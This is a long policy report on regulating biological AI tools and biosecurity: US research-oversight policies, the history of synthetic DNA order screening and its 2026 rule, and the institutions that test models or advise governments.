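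The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall were due to start a year later, after a grace period. GovAI published its findings eleven weeks after the grace period was due to end, and companies' reports were still hard to compare. The Commission can use its powers to obtain a missing report, but officials still need a common format to compare the reports they receive.

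### What biosafety officers said in Reno

Biosafety officers and compliance staff have to turn federal policy into forms, training and decisions about particular experiments. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports what 45 biosafety officers, compliance professionals and researchers thought of a 2024 US policy on dual-use research and pathogens with pandemic potential. The participants met for two days at the University of Nevada, Reno, in October 2024, about seven months before the policy was due to take effect. The organisers randomly assigned them to small groups, recorded the discussions and analysed more than 200,000 words of transcript.

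Most participants supported the policy's aims, but many couldn't work out what it required. It covered experiments that alter the range of hosts a pathogen can infect, for example, and one participant said researchers at the university did this "all the time" with low-risk organisms. Others asked what a risk mitigation plan should contain and who would judge it. "I'll train anyone on anything," one of them said. "I just need to know what to train." Another had asked the White House for the extra guidance it had promised on a separate DNA-ordering policy. Officials replied that there would be none and that they would like to hear what institutions had decided to do.

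Participants also expected the policy to affect how researchers write about their work more than how they do it. One predicted that scientists would become "wordsmiths" who describe their projects in ways that avoid review, and wondered whether the result would be a "paper regulation". Another called the policy "performative". Institutions would have to pay for the extra work themselves.

These were predictions, because the policy never took effect. The organisers recruited participants through professional networks and biosafety associations, and the article doesn't report how many held each view. But many of the complaints are specific enough to check against the July 2026 policy, which replaced the one the participants discussed.

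| Complaint in Reno | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Nobody defined words such as "potentially" | "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood" |
| Changing a pathogen's hosts could include routine work | Still listed, but only if serious harm to society could follow |
| No explanation of a risk mitigation plan | A definition with examples, such as limits on who can enter a laboratory |
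| No guidance from funding agencies | Agencies must issue guidance within 120 days |
| Only federally funded research is covered | The ban has the same limit, but funded institutions must report their risky private work |
| Only threats to people are covered | Animals and plants are covered too |
| No money for the extra work | No new money mentioned |

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, describes the new policy as "a single, clear standard". The policy is clearer than the old one in several places, but the phrase "non-trivial likelihood" is still very open to interpretation. The timetable is also tight. Institutions have 180 days to set up their review bodies, but agencies have 120 days to write guidance, so institutions could have only 60 days to apply it.

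Officials could find many of these problems before publication by sending ten real project descriptions to biosafety officers at several institutions and asking which ones the draft covers. If the answers differ, the definition needs more work. For a rule on biological AI tools, officials could ask model developers which of ten models it covers. Participants in the Reno workshop could have tested the 2024 policy this way, but they met after the government had finished the text.

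### Divided agencies and new presidents

The Congressional Research Service describes American oversight of biological research as a mix of federal law, guidance and self-governance. Only one programme has enforceable legal penalties, and it covers a limited list of dangerous agents and toxins. A scientist who designs a protein with AI, orders the DNA and tests the result may therefore deal with a different authority at each step.

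Fragmentation causes delay because each body waits for another to act. In Reno, one participant's biosafety committee had stopped preparing for the 2024 policy because colleagues expected the funding agencies to issue their own requirements. The July 2026 policy is meant to fix this. It replaces four earlier policies, creates one review board for all agencies and has the president's office clear every agency's plan. This should make the plans more consistent, although a single office can become a bottleneck.

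In *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, Gillum (2025) calls for leadership from the top of the federal government and for oversight throughout a project rather than mainly at the proposal stage. He has proposed a national agency for biosafety and biosecurity. In a reply, *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, Franz (2026) supports reform but warns that politicisation could undermine any new framework before it is established.

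The 2024 policy is an example of both delay and politics. An expert board had recommended clearer responsibilities, and the White House asked for comments on its proposals in September 2023, according to the Belfer Center's *Modernizing Biosecurity and Biosafety*. The policy came out in 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump withdrew it that month, and the replacement took another 14 months. Nearly three years passed between the request for comments and the replacement, which still needed guidance from every funding agency. NIH had paused some potentially dangerous research in June 2025, and Galen Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) reports that the pause would last until agencies had finished their guidance and review mechanisms.

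A president acting alone can undo an executive order or a White House policy. A statute is harder to undo but slow to amend. There are three common ways to keep a rule up to date without starting again. Under a sunset clause, the rule ends on a set date unless it is renewed. With delegated standards, legislators define the duty and a technical body writes and updates the details. A scheduled review requires officials to re-examine the rule by a certain date, but the rule stays in force.

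| Remedy | If nobody acts | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Restrictions based on uncertain evidence | Opponents only have to wait |
| Delegated standards | The existing standard stays, or none appears | Thresholds and test methods | The technical body may be slow or short of staff |
| Scheduled review | The rule continues unchanged | Duties that people need time to prepare for | Reviewers may change nothing |

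The 2023 executive order delegated updates to the Commerce Department, which could replace the 10²³ threshold with something better. But the department took more than ten months to propose its reporting rule, and the order didn't last much longer. The July 2026 policy relies on scheduled reviews, at least every four years. This is too slow for AI, since ChatGPT didn't exist four years before the policy came out. The policy's list of foreign entities of concern is reviewed every year, and the clause on computer design could have been put on the same schedule.

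A combination would probably work best for biological AI. Congress could put the basic duty in a statute, let a technical agency set the thresholds, and require a review every year, or sooner if a model crosses an if-then threshold. A sunset clause makes sense for a ban on a type of research, because scientists shouldn't have to prove that an old fear was mistaken. It makes less sense for a duty that requires companies to buy equipment and train staff, since they may delay the spending if the rule could soon expire.

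### Would early rules do more harm than good?

Some experts think governments should wait. Qureshi and colleagues favour regulation, but they cite Peppin and colleagues for the opposing view that today's biological AI tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk and that few robust models exist for assessing it. A rule based on so little evidence may target the wrong thing and be hard to remove. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, warns that acting too early can entrench "ineffective interventions", but also that waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

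The 10²³ threshold supports the case for waiting. If Congress had written it into a statute in 2023, developers of large protein models might still be filing reports while makers of smaller, specialised tools filed none, and officials could have mistaken those reports for oversight. Legislators might also have relied on Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power used to train biological models was growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, the largest models would have needed around 10²⁶ operations by early 2026, but the highest figure in Epoch AI's later survey is only about 10²⁴.

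Early rules can also slow useful research and push the riskiest work elsewhere. Participants in Reno worried that research would move abroad or to places with less oversight. The NIH pause disrupted research more directly, since some scientists had to stop work in 2025 and wait more than a year for the government to decide how to review their projects.

However, the 2023 order only required reports, a much lighter burden than a ban. These reports could have given officials the information to find a better measure than computing power. A bad reporting rule is also easier to undo than the open release of a dangerous model.

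More time doesn't guarantee a better rule. American experts had been debating oversight of dual-use biology since a National Research Council report in 2004, yet twenty years later the government produced a policy that biosafety officers couldn't interpret. Participants in Reno blamed this mainly on drafters not consulting the people who would have to apply the policy, a problem that waiting longer would not have fixed.

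The critics argue persuasively against broad restrictions on computational research, since the evidence of danger is weak and the restrictions could do serious harm to science. They have a less persuasive case against reporting duties and risk assessments for the few most capable tools. Governments could introduce both now, review them every year, and restrict a tool when tests show that it has a specific dangerous capability.

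## A full case: rules for ordering synthetic DNA

Screening of DNA orders has gone further from expert warning to enforceable rule than any other safeguard in this field. In 2002, virologists built a virus from DNA they had ordered. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will require federally funded life scientists to buy DNA only from suppliers that meet government screening standards. In between, the proposal to screen orders went through most of the stages from workshop to official rule, and stalled at several.

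### How screening works

A laboratory usually orders DNA by sending a supplier the sequence of nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) it wants. Before making the DNA, the supplier checks the sequence and the customer, or pays a specialist screening company to help.

To check the sequence, software searches a large database for the closest known match. If the match belongs to a listed pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order and a human expert reviews it. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as a rule-out test, which aims to establish with high confidence that an order is safe. A flag means only that the software couldn't establish this. Dangerous organisms also have harmless genes, and orders for those can cause false alarms.

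The supplier's staff confirm the customer's identity and look for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that doesn't fit the customer's job or an odd way of paying. If the sequence is worrying, they also ask what it is for. US guidance advises suppliers to contact the FBI if the answers don't resolve the concern.

Confidentiality complicates both checks. An order can reveal a company's trade secrets, and a database of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, compares orders with the database while both are encrypted.

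### Ten malicious orders in a million

False alarms are as much of a problem for DNA screening as for chatbot filters, because malicious orders are presumably very rare. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, ten of them malicious, and a screener catches 95% of the malicious orders and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These figures are invented, but they give

true alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

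Only about one flagged order in a thousand is malicious.

A rule requiring suppliers to refuse every flagged order would block about a thousand legitimate orders for each malicious one. It makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to check the customer more closely. If this second check clears 99% of about 10,000 harmless flagged orders and mistakenly clears 10% of the malicious ones, about 100 harmless orders and eight or nine malicious ones remain. The FBI could plausibly investigate about 109 orders, but it could hardly investigate all 10,000.

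The rule should also limit false alarms. If it sets only a minimum catch rate, a supplier can comply with a crude tool that flags far too many harmless orders, which would delay researchers' work. At half an hour per order, 10,000 reviews would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would save nine-tenths of that work. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop only 0.4 more malicious orders per million on average, though that could matter more if one of those orders would have led to a pandemic.

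Many suppliers may never receive a malicious order, so they can't learn from experience whether their screening works. Somebody has to test them with mock orders. Since no screening tool catches everything, suppliers also need to keep records so that investigators can trace an order that got through.

### From the poliovirus experiment to a shared protocol

| Date | Step | Who moved it | Legal force |
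|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Synthesis of poliovirus | University virologists | None |
| November 2009 | Shared screening protocol | Five DNA suppliers | A commitment by consortium members |
| October 2010 | First US guidance | Health department, after advice from an expert board | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Revised guidance | Health department, after two rounds of public comment | Voluntary |
| April 2024 | Screening framework | White House science office, on President Biden's order | Funding condition |
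| May 2025 | Order to replace the framework within 90 days | President Trump | Left researchers without a clear rule |
| November 2026 | National policy | White House | Funding condition with outside checks and penalties |

Eckard Wimmer, who led the poliovirus experiment at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, said he meant it as a warning. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that the result was not very surprising, since scientists had shown two decades earlier that DNA copied from poliovirus could make cells produce the virus. The policy debate changed because the Stony Brook team had started without any live virus.

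Suppliers and scientists acted before the government did. After the anthrax letters of 2001, a supplier called Blue Heron Biotech agreed to try out software that compared orders with a list of dangerous agents. In 2004 George Church circulated a proposal to screen every order, license DNA-making machines, and set up a clearing house that would look for related orders at other companies. He also suggested how to test and pay for such a system.

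In the same year, Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious crime. They were alarmed again in June 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter had a small piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London house. That summer seven suppliers formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby for sensible rules. It depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

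In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the government set common, mandatory standards for screening orders and tie federal funding to buying from suppliers that met them. An interagency group that formed in 2007 chose voluntary guidance instead, because officials could update it easily and wouldn't need to set up a regulator. A White House framework adopted the board's advice on funding seventeen years after the board gave it.

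Suppliers meanwhile argued about how much screening they could afford. A group of German companies drafted a code under which human experts would look at the closest match for each order. In July 2009 two large competitors, GeneArt and DNA2.0, announced a faster and cheaper automated check against a fixed list. Critics said it was weaker than what many companies already did, and the two had withdrawn it by September. In November they and three other suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol required human review of worrying orders. Price competition had nearly lowered the standard, but criticism from peers prevented that, at least among companies that cared about their reputations.

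### The guidance of 2010 and 2023

The health department published its draft guidance eight days after the suppliers launched their protocol, and the consortium said the two were largely consistent. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the final version, from October 2010, as the world's first national screening guidance.

Commenters on the draft asked for many of the things that experts still ask for. The draft covered only orders of at least 200 nucleotides, a threshold commenters called arbitrary. The department agreed and extended screening to all orders of double-stranded DNA, though tools still had to detect only dangerous sequences of at least 200 nucleotides. It declined to publish a list of dangerous sequences beyond those from regulated agents, because scientists couldn't yet reliably predict what a sequence would do. It told suppliers to keep records for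 eight years, the time limit for prosecuting illegal possession of a biological agent.

The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found in a 2015 report that companies widely followed the voluntary guidance. But the Center for Health Security (2025) points out that some companies skip screening to save money. Their cost advantage has grown as DNA has become cheaper, because the cost of having experts review flagged orders has not fallen.

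A Canadian team prompted the next revision by publishing its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in January 2018. The White House science office began a review that year, but it lapsed. The health department (HHS) restarted it in August 2020 by asking the public 25 questions, and published a draft in April 2022. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) came out in October 2023, five years after the review began, and was still voluntary.

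The new guidance lowered the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50 and extended the rules to RNA, research institutions and the makers of benchtop synthesisers (machines that print DNA inside a laboratory). It also covered harmful sequences from organisms that aren't on any official list. Many commenters found the definition of these sequences ambiguous and wanted the government to maintain a central database, while some warned that publishing one would create an information hazard.

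### From Biden's framework to Trump's replacement

President Biden's AI order of October 2023 tied federal research funding to screening. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024 and a final version in September. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that stated, publicly or on request, that they complied with the framework. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives 26 April 2025 as the starting date for the basic duties and 13 October 2026 for stricter ones, such as the 50-nucleotide minimum length for screening.

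On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first date, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also asked for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal money. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the deadline passed on 3 August without new guidance. Researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they weren't sure which rules applied. Some thought the 2023 guidance was back in force, and others thought the framework had permanently replaced it.

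The new policy arrived 15 months late and takes full effect in October 2027. That delays the 50-nucleotide requirement by about a year compared with the old framework's schedule for its stricter stage. The new rule is stronger, however, because the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own statements.

### How technical experts found and repaired a weakness

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that some screening tools missed. The team included the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies and several makers of screening software, so the people who learned of the weakness could also repair it. In a second test, the repaired software flagged 97% of the malicious sequences.

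Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues then gave four repaired tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). They cut 5,505 redesigned sequences into about 700,000 short pieces and added pieces of harmless sequences to measure false alarms. Two tools still reliably detected pieces of 50 nucleotides. A third missed too many and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but other versions of both did better.

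The result is reassuring, but the retest used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged when complete, so it can't show how many complete designs would escape detection. Several of the authors work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. A separate laboratory study of harmless proteins suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and escape detection by the repaired software. Wittmann and colleagues still expect screening by similarity to become less effective as AI improves. They want tools that predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for use.

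The team published its conclusions but withheld the detailed data as a potential information hazard. Researchers can request access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organisation in Geneva. This lets officials read how well the tools performed and specialists check the work. The arrangement isn't fully independent, because IBBIS took part in the study and offers its own free screening software.

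Good software also has to work within a supplier's normal procedures. Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to provide DNA that the researchers thought they should have stopped. The suppliers' consortium called the test misleading, because the companies knew that the orders were connected to prominent MIT laboratories and had screened them correctly. The test can't show what an unknown buyer would have received, but it does suggest that a buyer's respected affiliation strongly influences suppliers' decisions.

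### Standards that outlasted an executive order

Suppliers need an agreed standard before they can prove that their screening works. Biden's 2023 order gave the job of defining one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) asked suppliers, researchers and others how to verify compliance. EBRC's resulting report, *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), included a draft NIST guide for suppliers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security set up a website that listed suppliers claiming to comply, in line with one of the report's recommendations.

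NIST led the American side of an international working group that issued a standard for synthetic double-stranded DNA in 2024. The standard includes screening for harmful sequences of 50 nucleotides or more. NIST also compiled a set of test sequences, which lets researchers compare different tools on the same material.

Much of this work was unfinished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIST had not issued its specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security had not produced the stress tests assigned to it. But the international standard, the test sequences and the draft guide didn't depend on the order, and the people who had written them were still available. The 2026 policy could give NIST a much larger role because NIST had already done some of the groundwork.

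### What the November 2026 policy requires

The policy separates three jobs that the 2024 framework had mostly left to suppliers. Screeners check sequences, and NIST tests the screeners. Suppliers check customers, and the health department publishes a list of "Adherent Suppliers", the policy's term for suppliers that meet the requirements. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy from suppliers on that list.

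| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | The supplier's own statement | NIST verifies the screener, and the government lists the supplier |
| Minimum length for screening | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop machines | Manufacturers check the buyers | Machines must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
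| Buyers without federal money | Not covered | Not covered |

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern, which commenters had been requesting since 2010. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by acting as an adversary, which is useful because suppliers rarely or never see a real attack.

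The penalties are much the same as in the July 2026 policy on dangerous research: loss of funding, up to five years without new grants, and possible fraud cases. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to control DNA purchases centrally.

Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns they can't resolve. NIST still has to standardise the procedures, and the details will affect how many reports the FBI receives. In the example with a million orders, it would receive about 10,000 if screeners passed on every flag, and about 109 if they waited until somebody had checked the customer.

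### Gaps in the policy

The most serious criticism is that the policy exempts buyers who have no federal funding. These buyers carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A lone attacker is also unlikely to hold a federal grant. The policy can stop such a person only if suppliers screen all their customers, which it encourages but doesn't require. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will do so anyway. A company that already pays for a verified screener may find it simpler to check everyone than to sort customers by who funds them, but a company with only private customers doesn't have that reason to screen.

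Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose a goal that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. At exactly 80%, someone who picked three suppliers at random would have about an even chance of finding at least one that didn't. They also aim to stop malicious buyers from identifying suppliers that might let an order through. A public list of approved suppliers partly undermines this aim, although a company that isn't on the list may still screen. The best solution is for every supplier to be on the list.

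Funding is another weak point. NIST has to write standards, test screeners and maintain the sequence list before October 2027, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy doubting that the money will come. If NIST verifies only a few screeners in time, researchers could have too few approved suppliers, and officials would be under pressure to postpone the deadline.

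The report by 王 also describes the concerns of Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University. The rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, so machines without the new controls will remain in laboratories for years. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any, and would like more money to go to vaccines and hospital preparedness.

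Epstein and colleagues report that some experts consider screening requirements largely performative, because universities already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. This is a reasonable point about federally funded laboratories, which are the ones the policy covers, but it doesn't justify exempting private buyers, who may have no such oversight.

Like the July policy, this one is easy for a future president to change and requires a review only every four years. After the May 2025 order, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025) advised updating screening standards regularly. If NIST has the staff, it can presumably update its technical standards more often than the White House reviews the policy.

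### The open letter and two bills

Only Congress can extend the duty to screen orders to every supplier. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published a letter on 3 June 2026 calling for mandatory screening. The letter asked legislators to cover DNA synthesis machines as well as orders. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organisers, lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories. Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI, signed because she considers screening a practical response to tools that are advancing faster than safeguards.

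The AI executives' signatures attracted attention, but the letter asks for duties on DNA suppliers, not model developers, so it would place little burden on their companies. The suppliers' signatures are better evidence that the proposal is workable, although large suppliers have a commercial interest in it. The letter probably had little to do with the November policy, which President Trump had ordered a year before the letter appeared and which binds only people who take federal money.

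Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced their screening bill, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It covers sellers of benchtop machines as well as DNA suppliers, and would have the Commerce Department keep a list of sequences of concern. The House of Representatives also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. On 12 November NTI was still urging the sponsors to combine the two into a bill that requires binding rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years. It wants the combined bill to become law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the text.

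*Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that requiring all suppliers to screen orders would help American industry. Suppliers that refused would lose access to the world's largest market, and responsible companies would mostly have to continue what they already do. However, Congress has considered bills on DNA screening since 2023 and, despite support from industry, has not yet passed a comprehensive requirement.

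### Other countries

The United Kingdom's 2024 guidance resembles the American guidance of 2023 and remains voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require all suppliers in the EU to screen. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that national authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. They expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. New Zealand's government put mandatory screening into its Gene Technology Bill. That bill has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, so mandatory screening might have done better in a separate bill.

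American rules also affect foreign suppliers, because laboratories in the United States buy around 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A supplier in another country has to comply if it wants federally funded American customers. China has no national screening guidance, but large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and say they screen. The American market has less influence on suppliers that sell mainly in their own countries. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen.

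### Why this proposal advanced when others stalled

Mehta and Hopkins explain the progress using the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics come together. The pandemic and AI made the problem more visible, suppliers had developed a solution, and both parties had come to see biological weapons as a matter of national security. As evidence of momentum, they count three federal actions from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022. Federal activity has probably increased, but the count is a weaker measure of progress because it includes letters from members of Congress and bills that failed. It also leaves out the 2023 guidance.

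Biden's 2023 executive order created a reporting duty for developers of large biological models and a screening requirement for DNA purchases. After President Trump revoked the order, the reporting duty disappeared, but the screening requirement came back in a stronger form. The change of president therefore can't explain by itself why only the screening requirement returned.

Screening had paying customers and working software, and companies in the industry wanted their competitors to follow the same rules. Officials could describe compliance in terms a purchasing department understands, and most researchers would only have to switch suppliers. The reporting duty had only its flawed computing threshold, and no group of companies stood to gain from keeping the duty. Screening also works on physical material, so officials could act without first settling how much AI helps an attacker. Watermarks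 and most other safeguards inside models lack several of these advantages.

Officials also went furthest where they already controlled spending, and this was true in the states too. In 2021 a Maryland legislator proposed certifying DNA suppliers and fining uncertified ones up to $1,000 a day. An industry group objected that this was a federal matter, and the bill failed within two months. A year later California's governor signed a bill requiring the state university system to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards.

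## Institutions that keep experts and officials in contact

The White House took 17 years to act on an expert board's advice to make research funding conditional on DNA screening, and few officials stay in one job that long. When a proposal takes so long, someone needs to remember its purpose, as well as who opposed it and why.

Diplomats routinely change postings every few years, so a group of them can quickly lose what it has learned. Before a 2022 conference on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, several organisations taught diplomats how governments use scientific advice. In CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the analyst Richard Guthrie estimates that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of the national delegates in the room had received that teaching. If a quarter of a group changes jobs each year, 42% of the original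 members are left after three years and 24% after five.

A standing body has permanent staff or regular members, so it can keep its notes and contacts when individuals leave. It can also handle confidential information. A developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model wants contracts, secure computers and people it has dealt with before, and these take too long to arrange for a two-day workshop. When the next model comes out, the same team can repeat the test. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which would hardly have been enough time to recruit testers from scratch.

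The table compares seven bodies. Two test models for governments, two give scientific advice (one to the European Commission and one to the US Congress), and three bring together companies, experts or states.

| Body and its job | Who pays | Who takes part | Access to models or secrets | One output | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute: tests advanced models | UK government | Government technical staff | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its US counterpart, 2024 | Active |
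| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: tests models, develops voluntary standards | US government | Government technical staff | Unreleased models, if developers agree | Evaluation of DeepSeek's models, 2025 | Active, still reliant on voluntary agreements |
| Joint Research Centre: advises the European Commission | EU | Mostly Commission scientists | Public data, for its report on biology | Study of 480 biological AI systems, 2026 | Permanent |
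| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology: advises Congress | US government | Legislators and outside specialists | Information from federal agencies | Final report, 2025 | Temporary, main report delivered |
| Frontier Model Forum: shares safety practice among AI companies | Member companies | AI developers | Members' knowledge of their own models | Taxonomy of safeguards | Active |
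| AIxBio Global Forum: seeks international agreement on risks and safeguards | NTI and its donors | More than 25 experts | No special access announced | Framework for managed access, 2026 | Active, with two working groups |
| Biological Weapons Convention: bans biological weapons | Member states | Governments | No power to inspect | Draft report on strengthening the treaty | Last negotiating session under way |

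### Testing models for governments

In 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute and recruited technical staff from universities and AI companies. The United States created a similar institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Before Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two institutes jointly tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked. They published the results in November 2024.

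Unlike companies and universities, a government tester can, at least in principle, ask an intelligence agency whether any group is trying to do what a new model makes easier. The debate over uplift lacks evidence about intent more than anything else, and very little of that evidence will ever be public.

The main weakness is that both institutes need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model. A tester may fear that publishing harsh results will reduce its access next time. This problem doesn't arise with open models. The American Center could evaluate models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 because anyone could download them.

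The EU's AI Office has a three-year contract with SecureBio, which will adapt existing tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones where there are gaps, and measure how human experts do on the same questions. That is long enough to run the same test on several generations of models. The Office will still need its own staff who understand the tests, or it will lose that knowledge when the contract ends.

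### Advising the Commission and Congress

The European Commission has an in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, which in 2026 announced a study of the capabilities, infrastructure needs and real-world readiness of 480 biological AI models. Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, found the fastest progress where data is abundant and well structured, as it is for proteins, and slower progress in fields such as single-cell biology. They advise officials to focus on this pattern instead of benchmark headlines. They also found only one European institution, the Technical University of Munich, among the top 20 developers, so a European rule on biological AI tools would mostly have to cover tools made elsewhere.

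Because the study was done inside the Commission, some of the people who might use its findings knew about them early. The department responsible for digital policy commented on the study, and colleagues from the research department helped write it. The Commission isn't bound by the conclusions, which leaves its scientists freer to reach awkward ones. The Joint Research Centre (2025) had earlier released six outside studies on how to classify general-purpose models and assess their risks under the AI Act.

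The 2026 study is more than 100 pages long, but its section on biosecurity risks takes up less than a page because the Commission also wanted advice on competitiveness, computing and research funding. An official who needs to know which tools are dangerous would learn more from RAND's risk index.

In the United States, Congress got its advice on biotechnology from a temporary commission, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which included both serving legislators and outside specialists. A legislator who has helped write a recommendation can then introduce it as a bill.

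The Commission released its final report in April 2025 and asked Congress to invest at least $15 billion in biotechnology over five years. According to SCSP's *AI+ Biotechnology*, the Commission released the report at a summit on how the United States could "secure global leadership in biotechnology". Competition is an effective argument in Congress, but it can make safeguards look like an obstacle. A temporary commission also tends to close just as agencies start working on its recommendations, when they would have the most questions for its members.

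### What companies tell one another

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its member companies fund it. These companies know more than anyone else about how their own safeguards fail, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats through the Forum. A company may be willing to tell a competitor about a flaw that it wouldn't describe in public.

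Outsiders see only what the companies agree to publish. In a brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum sorted safeguards into five groups: limiting what a model knows, shaping how it behaves, monitoring its use, controlling access, and helping others defend themselves. The brief marks which safeguards appear in members' safety frameworks and which are experimental or only proposed, so officials can quickly check whether a measure they might require already exists.

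The Forum doesn't recommend any particular combination of safeguards, saying that researchers are still working out how to measure their effectiveness. That is a fair reason, but not choosing is also convenient for companies that use different safeguards. The brief is out of date too. It classes identity checks on users as experimental or proposed, but in April 2026 OpenAI released a biology model only to approved users. The Forum could fix this by revising the brief every six months and marking the changes.

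### NTI's forum and its working groups

NTI proposed an international forum on AI and biology in a 2023 report. The *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* backed the proposal and the rest of NTI's recommendations. The statement came from a working group of the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of nearly 70 countries with international organisations, non-profits and companies. NTI then took a paper on the forum's design to a meeting in Cambridge, England, where more than 25 experts advised on how to structure and run the forum. It first met in 2024 and is now called the AIxBio Global Forum.

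Two technical working groups do the detailed work and pass their results to the full Forum. Teran reports that more than 50 experts took part in the groups' sessions in autumn 2024. The first group met online on 25 September to discuss safeguards for biological AI tools, including a project to record metadata (information about how a design came about). This metadata could help a DNA supplier judge an unfamiliar sequence. The group concluded that screening would have to consider a protein's structure or predicted function as well as its similarity to known threats.

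The second group met on 17 October to discuss how to assess risk. Its members wanted regular scans for technical advances, standard ways to evaluate models, more testing by third parties, and an overall account of the dangers. One participant said the group's strength was its expertise in related fields, such as DNA screening and laboratory automation, because AI might become much more dangerous as those fields advance.

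| Request in autumn 2024 | What has come of it |
|---|---|
| Metadata for designs | A new standard, as one of NTI's pilot projects |
| Screening by structure or function | Research, but no tool ready for use |
| Regular scans of new technology | Two published in 2026 |
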